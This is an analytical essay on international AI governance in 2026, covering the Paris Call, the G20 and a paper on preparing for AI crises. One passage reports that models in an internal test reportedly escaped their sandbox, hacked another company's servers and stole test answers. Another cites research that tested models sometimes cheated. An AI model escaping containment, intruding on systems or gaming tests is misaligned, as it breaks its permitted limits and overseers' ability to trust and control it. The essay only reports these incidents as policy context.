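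Chatham House acknowledged that the Dialogue of Dialogues could not impose binding constraints on the US or China. It also could not compete with the groupings they lead, including Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Chatham House added that the dialogue could fragment AI governance further if governments handled it badly.

### The Paris Call as a test

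On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace that produced a more ambitious coalition. The Paris Call, available as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits its signatories to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents. Developers promise to set up ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use.

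Six states and ten companies signed at first, and others could still join, according to *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list of 10 November also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, but has only nine companies.

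The Paris Call does best on Wilkinson's second and third steps. France championed it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. Recruiting leading American labs directly partly answers the objection that a coalition without the US and Chinese governments cannot reach the companies building the most advanced AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the US government, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks.

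Signing up companies directly has its limits. The signatories commit to following safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, but the US government, the authority with the most power over OpenAI and Anthropic, is not part of the coalition. All signatories commit to independent third-party evaluation, but the developers pledge to support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth. After Seoul, there is good reason to wait and see which companies do what they promised.

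The first step is unfinished because the signatories still have to build the common evaluation framework they promised. They can build on an existing international network on AI measurement and evaluation, which the text mentions. The membership also supports the warning about power asymmetries. Sierra Leone is the only African state on the Dutch list, and there are no Latin American states. Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland, the three champions Chatham House suggested in February, are also missing.

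The coalition's link to the UN is weak. The Paris text mentions a Security Council meeting on AI in September but not the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, which would be natural places to check the coalition's methods and recruit more countries. The UK seems to have a different forum in mind for the fourth step. It wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of major economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

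This fits the role that Chatham House has been urging on the UK. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, 2026), a comment from October, calls on the UK to help advance cooperation among middle powers. In December, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argued that the UK could use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of increasingly powerful AI, but that it needs the US and China on board. Both belong to the G20, so the UK could put the Paris commitments to the two governments that matter most for frontier AI. Most of the 118 countries that the Advisory Body found were not part of any major AI initiative are also outside the G20, and would still depend on the UN for representation.

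## Preparing the UN and governments for an AI crisis

Rowan Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will reach agreement, whether through summits, coalitions or a G20 deal, before something goes badly wrong. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, they argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious for governments and companies to ignore, as they might be after a major AI accident or attack. They want governments, companies and the UN to have agreements, contacts and technical tools ready in case such a crisis comes.

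### Four barriers to agreement

The paper starts with the rivalry between the US and China. The US hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has little reason to constrain them through an international agreement. China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to its developers' training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

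International institutions are also weak. They lack technical staff and enforcement powers, the US has left several of them, and the UN tends to weaken its texts to reach consensus.

Private companies far outspend their regulators. The paper cites an estimate that the biggest cloud and data-centre companies would spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and the UK gave its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, £100 million over two years. Regulators often have to rely on what developers choose to tell them.

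The last barrier is a lack of shared facts. Governments are unlikely to agree on limits if they disagree about whether a danger exists. Trust in governments, the media and scientific institutions has fallen in many democracies, and companies control most technical evaluations of their own models.

Rowan Wilkinson and colleagues accept that limited coordination is still possible in narrow areas, but they do not think better-designed summits or clearer principles can remove these barriers.

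### Why a crisis might change this

A crisis might remove some of them, at least for a while. Political scientists use the term "focusing events" for rare, highly visible shocks that hold public attention and change what leaders think is politically possible. Governments that would normally veto an agreement may find it harder to do so after one. The opportunity is temporary, because public attention fades and governments return to their earlier interests.

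The paper describes three kinds of AI crisis. Somebody could misuse AI deliberately, for example to engineer a pathogen. A system could malfunction, as when an autonomous weapon misidentifies its target and starts a conflict. Or society could come to depend so heavily on a few AI providers that their simultaneous failure would disrupt banks, hospitals and food distribution.

The authors write that crises do not reliably lead to good governance, but "frequently produce governance of some kind". Whether that governance is fair, effective and durable depends heavily on what governments and institutions have prepared. Those that have prepared nothing will probably have to accept rules that others write.

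### Evidence from three crises

The evidence comes from desk research and 2025 interviews with crisis experts. The authors chose three crises that differed in scale and in how governments responded.

| Crisis | Harm, according to the paper | Governance that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | More than $2 trillion in asset value lost; simultaneous bank failures around the world | A larger role for the G20, a new Financial Stability Board, the Basel III capital rules for banks, and the Dodd-Frank Act in the US |
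| WannaCry cyberattack, May 2017 | More than 200,000 computers infected in 100 countries within a day; about $8 billion in costs worldwide | A centralised system for handling cyber crises in the UK, but little new international governance |
| COVID-19 pandemic, 2019–22 | More than 7 million deaths in official data; 19.2 to 36.3 million by estimates of excess deaths | Mostly separate national responses, and a later Pandemic Agreement with missing or non-binding guidance on critical points |

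In the financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to rescue banks, and they understood how the panic was spreading. Every major economy was suffering, so each had a reason to cooperate. Some of the reforms that followed work automatically. Regulators score the world's most important banks, and a bank that passes a threshold faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. Developing countries had little say in any of this, although the crisis hurt them too.

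WannaCry was ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed the update. It encrypted files at more than a third of the trusts that run England's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped its spread by buying a domain name. The UK's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated much of the response, largely through informal contacts with companies, because people trusted its expertise.

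During the pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency and issued plans, but it could not make governments follow them. Governments argued over the origin of the virus, competed for vaccines and treated scientific advice as a political matter.

From these cases the authors infer four conditions that favour lasting governance:

- The crisis harms all the major powers in similar ways.
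- Capable institutions already exist.
- The facts about what happened are clear.
- Somebody with legitimate authority can act quickly.

They think the financial crisis met all four. WannaCry met enough of them for the UK to reform its own institutions, but COVID-19 did not meet them despite its scale.

### How far the cases support the argument

Three hand-picked cases can suggest such conditions but cannot establish a rule, especially when only one case met all the conditions. The conditions also come from the same cases used to illustrate them.

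The paper also mentions, more briefly, the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986. The disaster harmed the Soviet Union and its neighbours much more than the US, and it was obvious whom to blame. States nevertheless agreed on binding conventions, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency gave them a place to negotiate. This supports the condition about existing institutions but weakens the case for the one about symmetric harm.

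Having an institution is not enough either, since the WHO existed long before COVID-19. The paper attributes the WHO's failure to its lack of enforcement powers and its weakened state. But the G20 also lacks enforcement powers, and it still became central to financial reform. In the financial crisis, by contrast, central banks and national regulators could carry out what the G20 agreed. An AI crisis would therefore test national authorities at least as much as the UN.

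WannaCry is weak evidence that crises lead to international change. The authors credit it with helping to clarify which cyberattacks states consider unacceptable, but according to a footnote, the UN had norms on the subject as early as 2015, two years before the attack. States later reaffirmed those norms and worked on putting them into practice. At most, this shows that a crisis can give new importance to an existing text, which still helps the paper's case for writing texts in advance.

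The paper also appears to favour two opposite kinds of crisis. It concludes from the 2008 financial crisis that shocks affecting all the major powers offer the best prospects for comprehensive governance, and from WannaCry that responses to narrow, technical crises may be easier to coordinate than responses to broad disruption. Both can be true if a crisis hits many countries but is confined to one sector, as the financial crisis initially was. But the authors expect AI crises to cascade, for instance from a cyberattack to a market panic, and such a crisis would quickly become too broad for any one sector's experts and institutions to handle.

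A more serious problem is that some AI disasters might leave no chance to do better afterwards. The paper lists loss of control over an AI system as one possible crisis, and if people could not regain control, a treaty ready for signature would be of little use.

Rowan Wilkinson and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They say that their case studies are not a comprehensive audit, that preparation guarantees nothing, and that AI could follow the pattern of climate change, where repeated warnings have produced inadequate commitments. They call their approach "explicitly second-best" to agreement in advance. These caveats make their claim easier to defend. Even without a proven theory of crises, governments can see that a prepared response is likely to be better than an improvised one.

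### The Kigali model

The paper's main proposal for speeding up a response is the off-the-shelf agreement, a treaty or protocol that negotiators draft in advance and governments adopt when they have the political support. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which states agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), chemicals used mainly for cooling. A US-led draft had been ready for years, so states could agree relatively quickly once their positions aligned.

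For an AI version, states would have to do three things. They would first settle its core, including its scope, main obligations and technical language, and agree in general terms on how to manage compliance. They would then divide it into modules, so they could adopt the parts that suited a particular crisis and amend them later. Finally, they would have existing bodies ready to monitor and enforce it, either alone or alongside new ones.

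The authors think governments would find it easier to work on a draft before a crisis, because drafting does not commit them to adopting the text or paying for it. Negotiators could leave the hardest questions, about enforcement, sovereignty and who pays, until the approval stage. That might get a draft written, but governments would then have to settle disputes such as China's objection to outside verification in the middle of an emergency.

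Kigali had advantages that efforts to govern AI lack. It amended the Montreal Protocol, an ozone treaty that almost every state had already joined and that had its own compliance procedure and a fund for developing countries. HFCs are mainly a climate problem, so states were using institutions that had worked on ozone to deal with climate change. AI has no comparable treaty to amend. The US also led the drafting on HFCs, whereas in 2026 it voted against the UN's Scientific Panel.

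Kigali is good evidence that a draft can save time when governments change their minds. But no sudden disaster preceded it, either, so it does not show that a crisis will change their minds.

### What the UN could prepare

Before Kigali, delegates held informal discussions alongside the official talks, where they could explore ideas without committing their governments. The paper suggests that the Global Dialogue could offer the same opportunity for AI. The Dialogue has no negotiated text, which limits its political weight but would be an advantage here. But it meets for only two days a year, so delegates would have to continue their discussions between meetings. The Dialogue also cannot deal with military AI, so they would need another forum for autonomous military systems, one of the paper's main examples of an emergency.

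The authors want ODET to develop protocols for AI incidents that cross borders. An organisation can activate its own procedures when a crisis falls within its mandate, without waiting for states to agree on a treaty. ODET could, for example, decide in advance which officials to contact and how to circulate technical information. It could not compel governments or companies to share information, and member states were unwilling even to name it as secretariat for the UN's two new AI bodies.

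ODET could start with existing laws. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including stolen model weights and loss of control. New York sets a reporting deadline of about 72 hours, and China also requires rapid reporting of serious incidents. A common format would make these reports easier to compare, but governments would still need to be willing to share them.

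Red lines would determine when these protocols take effect. If investigators found that somebody was using AI to design a biological weapon, for example, that could trigger an agreed procedure for reporting the threat. At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts called for global red lines.

For a red line to work as a trigger, somebody has to establish that an AI system or its user has crossed it. Bank regulators can calculate a score from data that banks must give them. There is no equivalent score for losing control of an AI system, and the developer may hold most of the evidence. The paper recommends that governments share intelligence and investigate jointly, but countries that blame each other for a crisis may find this hard.

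The authors expect open-ended multilateral talks to be too slow once a crisis has begun, and would rely instead on back-channels like the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Chinese researchers have also warned that AI is speeding up decisions and has "reduced the scope for diplomacy", Semafor reported. The UN would not run the response, but its meetings can help beforehand by developing a common language, so that officials who have only minutes to talk do not spend them arguing over what counts as an incident.

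The UN could also reduce the kind of unfairness that followed the financial crisis. The paper recommends including crisis preparation in the help that international institutions give poorer countries, and setting up regional hubs and shared monitoring facilities for states that cannot afford their own.

### Safety institutes and companies

National AI safety and security institutes, which already test models and have agreements with leading developers, would do much of the emergency work. Rowan Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the institutes formal roles in a crisis and fund that work. The institutes' international network could also host rapid-response teams of technical experts. The authors would begin with allies that already share intelligence, which is practical but would leave out China. Governments would separately define the conditions that activate their own emergency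 powers, with judicial limits and public scrutiny.

Companies would set up emergency channels to governments and build in ways to interrupt dangerous outputs or shut down a system. They would also agree among themselves who does what in a crisis. But conditions for such corporate protocols are currently "highly unfavourable", according to the paper, because the companies are competing intensely.

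### Were the events of 2026 the crisis?

Since the paper came out, AI incidents and warnings from the industry have made its subject more urgent. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test reportedly escaped their sealed environment, reached the internet, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, and stole the answers to the test, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the country's work and pensions ministry in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

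Between these incidents, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow the rollout of increasingly powerful tools. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the heads of other leading AI companies had joined the call. European technology executives then asked for global cooperation on regulation, as Forsdick (2026) reported in *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’*.

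The March paper predates all of this, so judging these events by its four conditions is an inference and not its authors' own finding. On that reading, they fall well short:

- **Symmetric harm:** The known victims were one company and one British ministry. Neither incident gave Washington and Beijing a loss in common.
- **Existing institutions:** The UK's AI Security Institute could study the problem, and in the same week as the Hugging Face incident it published research showing that every model it tested sometimes cheated. No international body had a mandate to respond.
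- **Clear facts:** OpenAI and Hugging Face gave few details, and some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger.
- **Concentrated authority:** The US system for approving new models was voluntary, and the July incident happened before any outside audit would have begun.

The calls for a slowdown are a more important change, because the paper expected companies to resist costly rules. Company leaders may now want governments to restrain them and their competitors together. But their appeals do little about the rivalry between the US and China. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked Washington in July to restrict the use of powerful Chinese models. China therefore has reason to suspect that a slowdown would protect the American lead. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) argued that Anthropic's warning deserved serious attention but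 should not become an excuse to protect American labs or deepen the rivalry with China. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quoted one expert's view that a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

These events look more like warnings than a shock that would break a deadlock, but they may still encourage governments to prepare. On 30 November, Burnham said he wanted a G20 deal on AI in 2027. The same day, the AI Security Institute reportedly said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover incident reporting, independent safety checks and people's ability to intervene, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). In a written answer published as UK Parliament's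 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British government said it would give full details of its G20 priorities only after the Miami summit.

The March paper, which Krasodomski co-wrote, described binding agreement as nearly impossible without a crisis. Krasodomski's December proposal for the G20 is more hopeful, but it depends on the US and China taking part, and that requirement has blocked agreement so far.

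If the G20 does not adopt the compact in 2027, British diplomats could keep it as an off-the-shelf agreement. To be useful in an emergency, it would need definitions, procedures and obligations, because governments would have no time to work these out from a list of principles. Countries outside the G20 would also need a say in the draft, perhaps through the Global Dialogue, to avoid repeating the experience of developing countries after 2008.
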